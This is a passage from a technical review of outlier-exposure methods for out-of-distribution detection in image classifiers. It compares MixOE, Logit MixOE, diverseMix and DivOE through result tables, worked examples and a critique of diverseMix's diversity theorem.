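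| Fine-grained | Butterfly | 32.8% | −1.8 | +5.7 | +7.4 |
| Fine-grained | Bird | 22.4% | −1.0 | +4.3 | +4.3 |
| Coarse-grained | Aircraft | 71.2% | +27.6 | +20.0 | +28.0 |
| Coarse-grained | Car | 87.4% | +12.5 | +12.2 | +12.5 |
| Coarse-grained | Butterfly | 88.5% | +4.9 | +6.4 | +5.4 |
| Coarse-grained | Bird | 68.7% | +29.3 | +17.6 | +23.2 |

Cut mixing beat the MSP baseline on fine-grained OOD in all twelve splits. Linear mixing beat it in eleven, but on the third Aircraft split it caught 16.5%, compared with 18.5% for MSP. That split has only 330 held-back pictures, so the two-point loss could easily be chance. The choice of held-back classes had a larger effect than the method, with the MSP baseline on fine-grained Aircraft data ranging from 15.9% to 29.9% across splits.

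Picking harder outliers from the same pool didn't have this effect. Zhang and colleagues tested OE with mining of the hardest outliers, and it lost between 1.0 and 4.9 points on fine-grained OOD. (The paper's main table repeats this method's Car figures under Butterfly. The full table in the appendix has the correct row, with an average loss of 1.0 points.) After they removed all the birds from the pool, the hardest remaining pictures were apparently still too unlike new species to help.

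On Bird, cut mixing raised the detection rate for new species from 22.4% to 26.7%, so nearly three quarters of them still passed as known. It also missed more of the easy cases than OE did. If a bird app received 1,000 pictures of new species and 1,000 pictures of cars, butterflies and aircraft, then at the reported rates the classifier trained with MixOE would catch about 53 more of the new species than the one trained with OE, but 61 fewer of the other pictures. Which classifier is better depends on what users upload. Car shows no such trade-off, because cut mixing matches OE on coarse-grained OOD and detects far more new car models.

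MixOE also improved accuracy on the known classes, by 0.9 points on average with linear mixing and 1.1 with cut mixing, while OE reduced it by 0.3. These datasets have only tens of training images per class, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the blends closest to the known-class images serve as extra training data.

### How much of the gain comes from the outliers

It isn't obvious why training on a blend of a sparrow and a traffic cone should help a network detect an unfamiliar bird, since the blend doesn't look like one. One explanation is coverage: the blend's features land where those of a new species would. A simpler possibility is that training on any blended images makes the network less overconfident. Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on blends of two ID images, without outliers, which provides a way to tell the two explanations apart.

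| Change in TNR95 with cut mixing | Aircraft | Car | Butterfly | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained, ID images only | +3.5 | +9.1 | +2.4 | +2.3 |
| Fine-grained, MixOE | +8.0 | +12.8 | +7.4 | +4.3 |
| Coarse-grained, ID images only | −4.1 | −12.2 | −2.9 | −4.4 |
| Coarse-grained, MixOE | +28.0 | +12.5 | +5.4 | +23.2 |

Mixing ID images alone gave between a third and 70% of MixOE's gain on fine-grained OOD. A good part of that gain therefore doesn't depend on outliers, which weakens the claim that MixOE works by widening the outliers' coverage. Adding outliers still improves results on every dataset, and on coarse-grained OOD it turns a loss into a large gain.

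ID-only mixing gets poor coarse-grained results because of its targets. The target for a blend of a song sparrow and a green jay splits all the probability between these two classes, so one of them always gets at least 50%. The network therefore never learns to be less than 50% confident, even on blends whose features lie far from every known class. With MixOE, the highest probability in the target can fall to $1/K$.

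Another option is to keep both losses, mixing ID images with each other and applying OE to whole outliers. This lowered accuracy by up to 10%, and TNR95 could be worse than the MSP baseline by 10% on coarse-grained OOD and 20% on fine-grained OOD. In the two-dimensional projection, some blends of ID images overlapped with the auxiliary outliers. The combined loss then trains the model to predict a 50-50 split between two species for one image and an even spread over all classes for another image with almost the same features. This conflict is called manifold intrusion. MixOE largely avoids it because its targets change gradually between the ID images and the outliers.

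### A less favourable rerun on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

Zhu and colleagues included MixOE among the baselines for DivOE, their method for pushing outliers towards the decision boundary. They used linear mixing for MixOE and tested on textures and scenes, which are coarse-grained novelty for these classifiers. The outliers came from Tiny-ImageNet for the two CIFAR datasets and from ImageNet-21K for ImageNet. The table gives FPR95.

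| ID data | MSP, no outliers | OE | MixOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 52.21% | 13.76% | 13.57% |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.71% | 27.67% | 35.26% |
| ImageNet | 75.23% | 61.94% | 70.12% |

MixOE was better than using no outliers, but it was clearly worse than OE on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. It was also slower, taking 0.53 seconds per training iteration on CIFAR-100 compared with 0.22 for OE. Zhu and colleagues say detection was weak because the original method was meant for fine-grained OOD and does not suit some more complex tasks.

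The original results give this explanation some support. Linear mixing was already 7.6 points behind OE on coarse-grained OOD for Aircraft and 11.7 points behind for Bird, and the gap on CIFAR-100 is 7.6 points. The rerun therefore conflicts with the original paper less than it first seems. But the type of novelty can't be the only cause, since linear mixing roughly matched OE on coarse-grained OOD for Car, Butterfly and CIFAR-10.

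The separate test sets for CIFAR-100 show where the loss comes from. These FPR95 figures average slightly lower than those above.

| Test set | OE | MixOE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places365 (scenes) | 77.42% | 72.95% | −4.47 |
| Textures | 54.11% | 61.78% | +7.67 |
| LSUN, cropped (scenes) | 4.58% | 33.56% | +28.98 |
| iSUN (scenes) | 0.07% | 2.96% | +2.89 |
| LSUN, resized (scenes) | 0.04% | 1.05% | +1.01 |

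About 80% of the gap comes from one test set, the cropped LSUN scenes, which OE had already nearly solved. MixOE did better than OE on Places365, the hardest set for OE, and did so with CIFAR-10 too (39.45% compared with 44.86%). But it did worse on Textures, the second hardest. Most of MixOE's loss was therefore on pictures that ordinary outliers already covered, although it didn't simply get worse on easy sets and better on hard ones.

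A shortage of whole outliers during training could explain this loss. Zhu and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$, so about half of the blends were mostly ID image, and the network was trained to keep some confidence on all but the purest outliers. On a hard task such as CIFAR-100, some ID images also get low confidence, so the threshold must be low to accept 95% of ID images. If the threshold is 0.30, a scene that the network treats like a blend with $\lambda = 0.35$ will pass as ID. This shortage does not easily explain the results of cut mixing on Aircraft, where $\alpha = 2$ made nearly pure outliers even rarer, yet TNR95 was as good as with OE. The pasted patches may compensate for the shortage because they show part of an outlier unaltered, whereas in a linear blend the ID image shows through everywhere.

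Zhu and colleagues also gave the blends much less weight. They used $\beta = 0.1$, a fiftieth of the original value, and say it worked best in their tuning. A weight this low gives the blends little influence, which could hold MixOE back. But if 0.1 really was the best value, raising $\beta$ would not help, because larger weights must have made detection worse on these datasets.

They also varied the number of auxiliary outliers. The figures below are FPR95.

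| Auxiliary outliers | CIFAR-100, OE | CIFAR-100, MixOE | CIFAR-10, OE | CIFAR-10, MixOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 26.72% | 35.28% | 12.64% | 14.26% |
| 5,000 | 33.64% | 37.32% | 15.16% | 15.66% |
| 1,000 | 38.40% | 40.78% | 16.74% | 15.80% |

OE lost more than MixOE did as the pool shrank. On CIFAR-100, OE's lead fell from 8.6 points to 2.4, and on CIFAR-10 MixOE moved slightly ahead. This would be expected if blending creates variety, since a single outlier can make a different training image with each ID image. It also suggests MixOE is most worth trying when outliers are scarce, although unblended outliers did better in these tests when the pool was large and suitable.

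Mixing worked even less well with the energy loss. Adding MixOE to that loss raised FPR95 from 18.15% to 31.90% on CIFAR-10 and from 27.86% to 38.14% on CIFAR-100. The soft target specifies a softmax confidence for every blend, but it's not obvious what the matching energy should be.

### Mixing logits as well as pixels

A more recent variant moves the mixing from the pixels to the network's outputs. Shinohara, Fukuda and Aizawa (2025), in *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection*, were concerned that pixel blends can be ambiguous and blur the boundary between ID and OOD data. Known classes and outliers are easier to tell apart in the logits, because a network trained with OE gives outliers nearly equal logits for all classes. Their method, Logit MixOE, runs the ID image and the outlier through the network separately and averages the two sets of logits:

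$$\tilde{z} = \lambda z(x_{\text{in}}) + (1-\lambda)z(x_{\text{out}})$$

It then trains these mixed logits towards the same soft target $\tilde{y}$ as MixOE. This step alone adds no new inputs to training, because it blends logits rather than pictures. A second loss term, $\|\tilde{z} - z(\tilde{x})\|_2$, penalises any difference between the mixed logits and the network's logits for the pixel blend $\tilde{x}$. If "green jay" has a logit of 10 for the ID image and 0 for the outlier, then with $\lambda = 0.6$ the blended picture should get a logit of 6. This consistency term keeps the output from changing suddenly between an ID image and an outlier, and it can also be added to ordinary MixOE.

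Shinohara and colleagues used three of the original datasets with the same kind of network and the same outlier source. The table shows their FPR95 with $\alpha = 1$, and the accuracy on Bird.

| Method | Bird | Aircraft | Butterfly | Bird accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixOE | 3.50% | 1.22% | 1.43% | 84.88% |
| MixOE with consistency term | 0.37% | 0.52% | 1.56% | 79.63% |
| Logit MixOE | 12.75% | 5.90% | 3.52% | 82.75% |
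| Logit MixOE with consistency term | 0.83% | 0.00% | 1.04% | 81.50% |

They describe the OOD data as the held-back classes, but this is hard to believe. Linear MixOE had an FPR95 of 71% to 75% on new bird species in the original tests, and here it has 3.5%. The new results suggest that the evaluation used the original ID validation sets. Nearly all the Bird results are multiples of 1/800, while those for Aircraft and Butterfly are multiples of 1/576 and 1/768. The validation sets for the first split contain 809, 604 and 798 images, and dropping the last incomplete batch of 32 leaves 800, 576 and 768. The ID test sets are much larger, with thousands of images.

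The figures most likely come from validation data, for which Zhang and colleagues took the OOD images from the WebVision pool. If so, the figures measure how well a network recognises more pictures from its own outlier source, which is much easier than recognising a new species.

On that easier task, mixing logits alone was worse than mixing pixels on all three datasets, as one might expect, since it adds no new inputs. The consistency term accounted for most of the difference. With it, the two kinds of mixing are too close to rank on Bird, where one wrongly accepted picture in 800 changes the score by 0.125 points. But the term also cut MixOE's accuracy on Bird by more than five points.

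These experiments provide little evidence about fine-grained OOD, but they do bear on the shortage of whole outliers. Shinohara and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 10, with higher values producing fewer nearly pure blends. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.3 to 10 increased the FPR95 of ordinary MixOE from 1.63% to 8.12% on Bird, from 1.04% to 3.30% on Aircraft and from 1.30% to 4.30% on Butterfly. An $\alpha$ of 0.1 was also worse than 0.3 on all three, so some more evenly mixed blends seem to help even with detecting pictures from the outlier pool.

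## Mixing outliers with one another

Every MixOE blend contains part of an ID image, so the network sees few whole outliers, and no blend combines two different kinds of outlier. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (Yao, Han and colleagues, 2024) blends the outliers with each other instead. Its method, diverseMix, is meant for pools that contain too few kinds of content and would cost too much to expand. It can overlay a photograph of a traffic cone on one of an armchair to make an image that matches nothing in the pool. Because both images are outliers, the blend needs no soft target, and the network learns to reject it.

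A toy example with points on a plane shows the intended effect. The ID data form three clusters, and the outliers come from other clusters further out. A classifier trained without outliers fails to detect the OOD points. With ten outlier clusters, it detects some OOD points but overfits to those ten clusters. It does better with 1,000 clusters. Mixing points from the ten clusters also improves detection, without any new data.

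### Choosing the mixing weight

Ordinary mixup draws the mixing weight $\lambda$ from the same Beta$(\alpha,\alpha)$ distribution for every pair. Yao and colleagues argue that many of the resulting blends are useless because the network can already reject them. Their method therefore favours whichever of the two originals the network more readily mistakes for ID data. One training step goes like this:

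1. Draw $N$ ID images and $N$ outliers.
2. Run the current network on the outliers and compute a detection score $S(x)$ for each.
3. Shuffle a copy of the outlier batch and pair each outlier with the one now in its position.
4. Convert the two scores in each pair into shares that sum to one.
5. Draw $\lambda$ from a Beta distribution that depends on these shares, and blend the pair.
6. Train on the ID images and the blends.

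For a pair $x_i$ and $x_j$, the formulas are

$$\hat{s}_i = \frac{e^{S(x_i)/T}}{e^{S(x_i)/T}+e^{S(x_j)/T}},\qquad \lambda\sim\text{Beta}(\hat{s}_i\alpha,\ \hat{s}_j\alpha),\qquad \hat{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j$$

The temperature $T$ controls how much a difference in scores matters. The mean of a Beta$(a,b)$ distribution is $a/(a+b)$, so the mean of $\lambda$ is $\hat{s}_i$. A larger $\alpha$ keeps $\lambda$ closer to that mean.

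Suppose the bird classifier gives a toy parrot a score of 8 and a traffic cone a score of 6. With $T = 2$, the parrot's share is $e^4/(e^4+e^3)$, or about 0.73, and the cone's is 0.27. With $\alpha = 2$, the parrot's weight comes from Beta(1.46, 0.54) and is more than one half in about 80% of draws. If the draw is 0.7, a pixel whose brightness is 200 in the parrot picture and 100 in the cone picture has a brightness of 170 in the blend. At $T = 10$, the parrot's average weight would be only 0.55. If the two scores were equal, every weight between 0 and 1 would be equally likely.

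In this example, more than a third of the draws give the parrot over 90% of the weight, which leaves its picture almost unchanged. Unlike MixOE, diverseMix therefore keeps many nearly unchanged outliers in training when $\alpha$ is small.

Yao and colleagues treat a high score as a sign of novelty. Training lowers the scores of outliers the network has already seen, so the network probably hasn't yet learned to reject an outlier that still scores high. But a toy parrot might keep a high score after the network has seen it fifty times because it looks like a bird. The score measures how informative an outlier is, much like the score in greedy sampling, so diverseMix favors hard outliers as well as varied ones.

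The main experiments use the energy loss. With $S(x)=\log\sum_k e^{z_k(x)}$, the negative energy, the outlier-related part of the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{in}}}\left[\max(0,\ m_{\text{in}}-S(x))^2\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}\sim D_{\text{mix}}}\left[\max(0,\ S(\hat{x})-m_{\text{out}})^2\right]$$

where $D_{\text{mix}}$ is the set of blends, and $m_{\text{in}}$ and $m_{\text{out}}$ are the two margins. If $m_{\text{out}}$ is 5, a blend that scores 7 costs 4, and a blend that scores below 5 costs nothing. The network has to process the blend to find its score, which need not lie between the scores of the originals. Compared with ordinary training on outliers, the main extra work is the scoring pass in step 2. Mixing also improved detection when Yao and colleagues replaced the energy loss with the OE loss or with an absent category.

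### A bound on the detection error

The theory behind diverseMix concerns a detector $h$ that outputs 1 for inputs it accepts as ID and 0 for inputs it flags as OOD. Its error on a distribution $P$ is $\epsilon_P(h,f)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}|h(x)-f(x)|$, where $f$ gives the correct answer. For a detector that only outputs 0 or 1, this is the share of inputs it gets wrong. Let $P$ be the test distribution, a mixture of ID and OOD data, and let $\tilde{P}$ be the training distribution, a mixture of ID data and auxiliary outliers. $H^*_{\text{aux}}$ is the set of detectors with the lowest possible error on $\tilde{P}$. Theorem 1 gives a bound that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

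$$\epsilon_P(h,f) \le \hat{\epsilon}_{\tilde{P}}(h,f) + \epsilon(h,h^*_{\text{aux}}) + \sup_{h'\in H^*_{\text{aux}}}\epsilon_P(h',h^*_{\text{ood}}) + \mathcal{R}_m(H) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2M}} + \beta$$

The terms on the right are:

- $\hat{\epsilon}_{\tilde{P}}(h,f)$ is the error on the $M$ training examples.
- $\epsilon(h,h^*_{\text{aux}})$ is the disagreement between $h$ and a detector from $H^*_{\text{aux}}$, weighted by the difference between the training and test densities. Good training should bring it close to zero.
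- The supremum is the distribution shift error. It compares each detector in $H^*_{\text{aux}}$ with $h^*_{\text{ood}}$, a detector that is ideal for the test distribution, and takes the largest disagreement on test data.
- $\mathcal{R}_m(H)$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily the available family of detectors $H$ can fit random labels.
- The square root shrinks as the number of training examples grows, and $\beta$ is a constant related to the errors of the ideal detectors.

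More training on the same outliers does not change the distribution shift error. Suppose half of the test inputs are known birds, a quarter are cars and a quarter are boats, and the outlier pool contains only traffic cones. Any detector that accepts the birds and rejects the cones is ideal on the training distribution, whatever it does with cars and boats. The worst of these detectors accepts both and is wrong on half of the test inputs, so the distribution shift error is 50%. If we add cars to the pool, detectors that accept cars are no longer ideal. The worst remaining detector still accepts boats but rejects cars, so the error falls to 25%.

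Theorem 2 generalises this example. Yao and colleagues divide the outliers into groups by semantic class, such as cones, cars and armchairs. They define one outlier set as more diverse than another if it covers all the same classes and at least one more. This definition is much coarser than the one in DOS, which is based on distances between outliers in feature space.

Let $H^*_{\text{div}}$ be the set of detectors that are ideal when training uses the more diverse set. A detector that handles every class in the larger set also handles every class in the smaller one, so $H^*_{\text{div}}$ is a subset of $H^*_{\text{aux}}$. The largest disagreement within a subset cannot exceed the largest disagreement within the whole:

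$$\sup_{h\in H^*_{\text{div}}}\epsilon_P(h,h^*_{\text{ood}}) \le \sup_{h\in H^*_{\text{aux}}}\epsilon_P(h,h^*_{\text{ood}})$$

If the other terms stay small or constant, the more diverse set has a bound that is at least as low.

### Limits of the diversity argument

"At least as low" allows for no improvement at all. In the example, adding kites to a pool of cones would leave the distribution shift error at 50%, because the test data contain no kites. The extra class helps only if it rules out mistakes that matter at test time, which nobody can check in advance. (In the Wasserstein bound of Wang and colleagues, adding kites could even make things worse, by moving the pool further from the real OOD data.)

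Theorem 2 also compares upper bounds, so the detector with the lower bound can still have the higher error. For example, bounds of 50% and 25% are compatible with real errors of 5% and 10%, respectively. The distribution shift error describes the worst detector that fits the training data, but training produces one particular detector, which may do much better. A network trained on birds and cones will probably reject many cars, even though the training data doesn't require it to.

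The definition only ranks a set against its own supersets, which is its most serious limit for anyone choosing outliers. A team with room for 100,000 outliers might have to choose between 100 pictures from each of 1,000 classes and 10,000 from each of ten. If the ten classes are among the 1,000, the wider choice is better by Theorem 2, but the theorem assumes that the errors from training stay small in both cases, which may not hold with only 100 pictures per class. If neither set of classes contains the other, the theorem doesn't rank them. In the example above, a pool of cones and cars would work better than one of cones, kites, lamps and armchairs, despite having half as many classes.

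Yao and colleagues partly fill this gap with an experiment on CIFAR-100. When they held the outlier set at 10% of its original size and reduced the number of classes in it, detection got much worse for every method they tested. Detection stayed fairly stable when they kept all 1,000 classes and reduced the number of images. This is better evidence for diversity than the theorem, because it separates the number of classes from the number of images. It fits the POEM experiments, in which three times as many random outliers from the same pool made almost no difference. Since the test sets were coarse-grained, though, it's unclear whether the same would hold for new species of bird.

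The subset step also requires a family of detectors flexible enough that the best detector for the larger pool is also ideal for the smaller one. A small network might learn to reject cars only by letting some cones through, in which case $H^*_{\text{div}}$ would not be a subset of $H^*_{\text{aux}}$. The proof therefore assumes fully connected networks up to four units wider than the input dimension, which can approximate almost any function if they have enough layers. But a more flexible family also has a higher Rademacher complexity, which can raise the bound on the error rate above 100% and make it useless.

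*RODEO* (2025) gives a separate argument for diversity, based directly on worst-case error. In its simplified setting, the ID data form one tight cluster, the training outliers form another some distance away, and the test outliers could lie anywhere else. Even the best detector then has a worst-case error of 50%, because it may accept every outlier in a direction that the training outliers don't cover. *RODEO* therefore spreads the training outliers evenly over a sphere around the ID data. Diversity here means covering all directions, so a pool with a thousand classes would still fall short if they all lay on one side of the ID data.

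### Whether a blend counts as a new class

Theorem 2 applies to larger collections of outliers. To extend it to blends, Yao and colleagues assume that a blend of two outliers from different classes belongs to neither class when $\zeta < \lambda < 1-\zeta$, where $\lambda$ is one image's share of the blend and $\zeta$ is some positive number (Assumption 1). If $\zeta$ is 0.2, for example, a mix of a cone and an armchair is neither one when it is between 20% and 80% cone. Ten classes form 45 pairs, so if every pair produced one new class, mixing would increase the number of classes from 10 to 55.

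Ordinary mixup, by contrast, treats a blend as partly one class and partly the other. This difference matters little in training, because the network should reject the blend either way, but the theory depends on the blend being something new.

Lemma 1 then states that mixing enlarges the input space of the outliers. Let $\mathcal{X}_{\text{aux}}$ be that space, and let $\mathcal{G}\mathcal{X}_{\text{aux}}$ contain every possible blend of two points in it:

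$$\mathcal{G}\mathcal{X}_{\text{aux}} = \{\lambda x_1+(1-\lambda)x_2 : x_1,x_2\in\mathcal{X}_{\text{aux}},\ \lambda\in[0,1]\},\qquad \mathcal{X}_{\text{aux}}\subset\mathcal{G}\mathcal{X}_{\text{aux}}$$

By Theorem 3, which applies Theorem 2 to these two sets, the upper bound on the error is no higher after training with blends than after training with the original outliers.

Lemma 1 is weaker than it appears. At $\lambda = 1$, a blend is just the first outlier, so the larger set contains every original outlier whether or not mixing changes meaning. The same is true of adding random noise, as long as the noise can be zero. But a noisy traffic cone is still a traffic cone, so noise enlarges the set of images without adding any classes. Any real gain from mixing therefore depends on Assumption 1.

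A comparison with other ways of altering outliers gives this assumption some support. The table shows Yao and colleagues' FPR95 results for different alterations. Cutout blanks out part of the picture, and colour jitter randomly changes its colours. The first row comes from a comparison of mixing strategies and appears to show the same training with unaltered outliers.

| Treatment of the outliers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
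|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 5.43% | 16.30% |
| Gaussian noise | 6.69% | 19.94% |
| Cutout | 7.20% | 19.12% |
| Colour jitter | 8.83% | 24.36% |
| diverseMix | 1.92% | 8.51% |

The three treatments that preserve meaning all made detection worse, even though they increase the variety of the images. Part of diverseMix's advantage comes from its score-based weights, but mixing with fixed random weights also beat all three treatments, so mixing does something that these simpler alterations don't. It is harder to tell whether its advantage comes from creating new classes, because blends also differ from noisy images in many other ways.

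Even if Assumption 1 is true, it rules out only the two classes that went into the blend. The blend could still belong to a third class that the pool already contains, in which case it adds nothing new. Worse, it could belong to one of the known classes, which would violate Theorem 2's requirement that all the added outliers be OOD. Suppose a classifier of handwritten symbols knows the plus sign, and its outlier pool contains minus signs and vertical bars. A 50-50 blend of a minus sign and a vertical bar is a faint plus sign, and diverseMix would train the network to reject it.

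With photographs this seems unlikely, since an average of a cone and an armchair doesn't look like a sparrow. The risk is greater if the outliers surround the ID data, as on the sphere in *RODEO*. The midpoint between two outliers on opposite sides of the sphere is the centre, where the ID data are. Most pairs would be safer, because two random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so the midpoint is about 71% as far from the centre as the original outliers. Mixing would then mostly produce outliers somewhat closer to the ID data, and these may be more informative than the originals.

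The network might also learn to recognise the blending itself. Blended pictures have ghostly outlines and reduced contrast, which ordinary photographs lack, and a network that rejected them for these features would learn little about unfamiliar content. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* warns of a similar shortcut when outliers come from a different dataset. The network must learn more than this shortcut from diverseMix, because detection also improves on unblended test pictures.

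### Results on CIFAR

The CIFAR experiments use ImageNet-RC as the outlier pool and a DenseNet as the network. The figures are averages over six coarse-grained test sets. All the methods in the table except MSP use outliers.

| Method | FPR95, CIFAR-10 | FPR95, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | ID accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 58.98% | 80.30% | 73.13% | 74.05% |
| OE | 9.66% | 19.54% | 94.93% | 74.25% |
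| Energy loss | 4.62% | 19.25% | 96.68% | 72.39% |
| NTOM | 4.00% | 18.77% | 96.69% | 74.52% |
| POEM | 2.54% | 15.14% | 97.79% | 73.41% |
| MixOE | 14.54% | 27.71% | 92.93% | 75.15% |
| DivOE | 11.41% | 18.91% | 95.00% | 74.08% |
| diverseMix | 1.92% | 8.51% | 98.24% | 74.60% |

Yao and colleagues report that diverseMix reduces FPR95 by 24.4% on CIFAR-10 and 43.8% on CIFAR-100 relative to POEM, the best competing method. On CIFAR-10 the absolute reduction is 0.62 percentage points, so out of 10,000 OOD images, diverseMix would wrongly accept 192 and POEM 254. AUROC was almost identical, at 99.42% for diverseMix and 99.40% for POEM. The table doesn't report variation between runs, and a gap this small could be chance. The CIFAR-100 result is more convincing because the absolute reduction is 6.63 points, or 663 fewer mistakes per 10,000 OOD images.

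The FPR95 figures for OE, the energy loss and POEM match those in Ming and colleagues' POEM paper to the last digit, so Yao and colleagues probably copied them. If so, differences in training could account for part of the gap between these methods and mixing. Yao and colleagues' own run with what appear to be unaltered outliers had an FPR95 of 16.30% on CIFAR-100, about 3 points better than the 19.25% that the table gives for the energy loss. Compared with this run, mixing lowered FPR95 by 7.8 points instead of 10.7, which is still a large gain because it removed about half of the remaining errors.

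The paper discusses DOS but leaves it out of the table. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, which used the same known classes and outlier pool, DOS had less than half the FPR95 of POEM. But POEM's FPR95 was 6.9% in those experiments and 15.14% in this table, so the two sets of results are too different to show whether DOS or diverseMix is better. Still, they make the claim that diverseMix was the best method available hard to accept.

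Training with diverseMix didn't reduce accuracy on the known classes of CIFAR-100. Training with the energy loss and random outliers lowered accuracy from 74.05% to 72.39%, while diverseMix, which uses the same loss, had 74.60%. If many blends had looked like known classes, accuracy or detection would probably have been worse. MixOE had the highest accuracy but detected coarse-grained OOD data less well than OE, as it had in Zhu and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100.

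### Results on ImageNet

The larger benchmark uses 200 ImageNet classes as ID data and the other 800 as the outlier pool. It divides the OOD data into near-OOD, which resembles the known classes, and far-OOD, which does not. The near-OOD sets are SSB-hard and NINCO. The far-OOD sets are iNaturalist (plants and animals), Textures and OpenImage-O (a broad collection of web photographs). The table gives FPR95 for a ResNet, and the averages are over all five sets.

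| Method | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | Average | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, no outliers | 70.35% | 54.51% | 60.85% | 85.81% |
| ODIN, no outliers | 69.06% | 50.90% | 58.16% | 85.81% |
| OE | 59.12% | 54.95% | 56.61% | 85.52% |
| Energy loss | 60.67% | 58.07% | 59.11% | 84.94% |
| MixOE | 68.43% | 50.51% | 57.68% | 86.35% |
| diverseMix | 59.81% | 48.58% | 53.07% | 85.95% |

diverseMix had the best average, 3.5 points ahead of OE. This lead comes entirely from far-OOD data, where it was 6.4 points better. On near-OOD data, OE was slightly better on both FPR95 and AUROC. Compared with the energy loss on unmixed outliers, diverseMix gained 9.5 points on far-OOD data and only 0.9 on near-OOD data. Its average AUROC of 89.36% was barely higher than the 89.05% of OE.

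Here OE improved near-OOD detection by 11 points over MSP but did not improve far-OOD detection. Zhang and colleagues found the reverse with birds and cars, where ordinary outliers helped with coarse-grained OOD and did little for fine-grained OOD. The difference probably comes from the outlier pools. Zhang and colleagues had removed all birds from theirs, whereas the 800 remaining ImageNet classes include many animals and objects similar to the 200 known ones. These 800 classes are likely to resemble the near-OOD pictures more than they resemble close-ups of textures.

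If so, diverseMix improved detection mainly where the original outliers gave poor coverage. Yao and colleagues speculate that their blends are more representative of far-OOD data. A method for increasing diversity should help where coverage is poor, but this pattern also limits what diverseMix can do for a bird app. When the pool contains no birds, blending its pictures is unlikely to produce anything like a new species. Even with a pool that suited the near-OOD data, the classifier accepted about 60% of the near-OOD pictures as known.

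### Other mixtures since 2024

Most later methods do not mix outliers with one another. Shinohara and colleagues followed MixOE in mixing one ID image with one outlier. In its review of methods that synthesise outliers, *AOE* (2026) lists MixOE, the worst-case method of Wang and colleagues, and DOE, which makes hard outliers by perturbing the model. None of the three mixes outliers with one another. There appears to be no direct successor to diverseMix yet, so the evidence for this kind of mixing still comes mainly from the original paper.

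*DROID* (2025), a method for detecting requests that a chatbot was not built to handle, applies an assumption similar to Assumption 1 to text. It creates outliers by taking a weighted average of the embeddings (numerical representations) of two requests from different known classes, with the weight drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. A blend of "book a flight" and "cancel my card" should mean neither, so the detector learns to reject it. Results were most stable with about 500 of these blends and 500 real outliers per epoch.

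Mixing known classes needs no outlier pool, but a blend dominated by one ingredient does more harm than it would when mixing outliers. *DROID* makes all mixing weights equally likely, so one blend in ten is at least 95% a single known request, and it still trains the detector to reject that blend. In diverseMix, a blend that is 95% traffic cone is harmless because the classifier should reject traffic cones anyway.

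## Pushing outliers towards the decision boundary by gradient steps

Mixing alters an outlier without regard to which changes would fool the network. The network's gradient can be used to find those changes, because it shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the network's confidence. Diversified Outlier Exposure (DivOE; Zhu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2023) uses this gradient to turn easy outliers into hard ones during training. If the bird classifier already spreads its probability evenly for a traffic cone, DivOE adjusts the picture until the network confidently classifies it as a bird, then trains the network to reject the adjusted picture too.

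### One training step

DivOE fine-tunes a classifier that already works on ID data. With the default settings, each step goes like this:

1. Draw 128 ID images and 128 outliers.
2. Set aside a fraction $r = 0.5$ of the outliers, which is 64 pictures.
3. Change the pixels of these 64 in five small steps, each in the direction that raises the outlier loss.
4. Train on the ID images, the 64 changed outliers and the 64 unchanged ones.

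The outlier loss is the one from OE, $\ell_{\text{OE}}(x) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k(x)$, which is lowest for an even prediction. The rule for changing an outlier is

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\mathcal{B}[x^{(0)};\,\epsilon]}\left(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_{x^{(t)}}\,\ell_{\text{OE}}(x^{(t)})\right)\right)$$

where $x^{(0)}$ is the original picture and $\alpha$ is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's gradient, so every pixel moves by $\alpha$, however weak its gradient is. The projection $\Pi$ then pulls back any pixel that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value. The default $\epsilon$ is 0.05, or about 13 of the 255 brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

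The network then trains on the loss

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{\text{ID}}\ell_{\text{CE}}(x,y) + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{(1-r)n}\sum_{\text{unchanged}}\ell_{\text{OE}}(x') + \frac{1}{rn}\sum_{\text{changed}}\ell_{\text{OE}}(x'+\delta)\right)$$

where $\ell_{\text{CE}}$ is cross-entropy, $m$ and $n$ are the numbers of ID images and outliers, and $\delta$ is the total change to an outlier. The changed and unchanged outliers have separate averages, so the two groups count equally whatever their sizes. At $r = 0.1$, each changed outlier would have nine times the weight of an unchanged one.

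Zhu and colleagues derive this loss from a more general objective, in which $L_0$ is the loss on the original outliers and $L_\Delta$ the loss on the changed ones:

$$(1-\beta)L_0 + \beta\max_\Delta\left(L_\Delta - L_0\right)$$

The paper treats $r$ as the practical counterpart of $\beta$, but the two correspond only loosely. Collecting the terms gives $L_0$ a weight of $1-2\beta$. Unlike the practical loss, the loss with $\beta$ would therefore drop the original outliers at $\beta = 0.5$ and reward overconfidence on them at higher values.

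### A one-dimensional example

Suppose the input is a single number $x$ and the network has two classes with logits $x$ and $-x$. The outlier loss is then $\log(e^x + e^{-x})$. An outlier starts at $x = 0.3$, the step size is 0.05, and $\epsilon = 0.1$.

| Step | Position | Loss | Top probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.30 | 0.737 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.753 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.771 | 0.69 |
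| 3 | 0.45, projected back to 0.40 | 0.771 | 0.69 |

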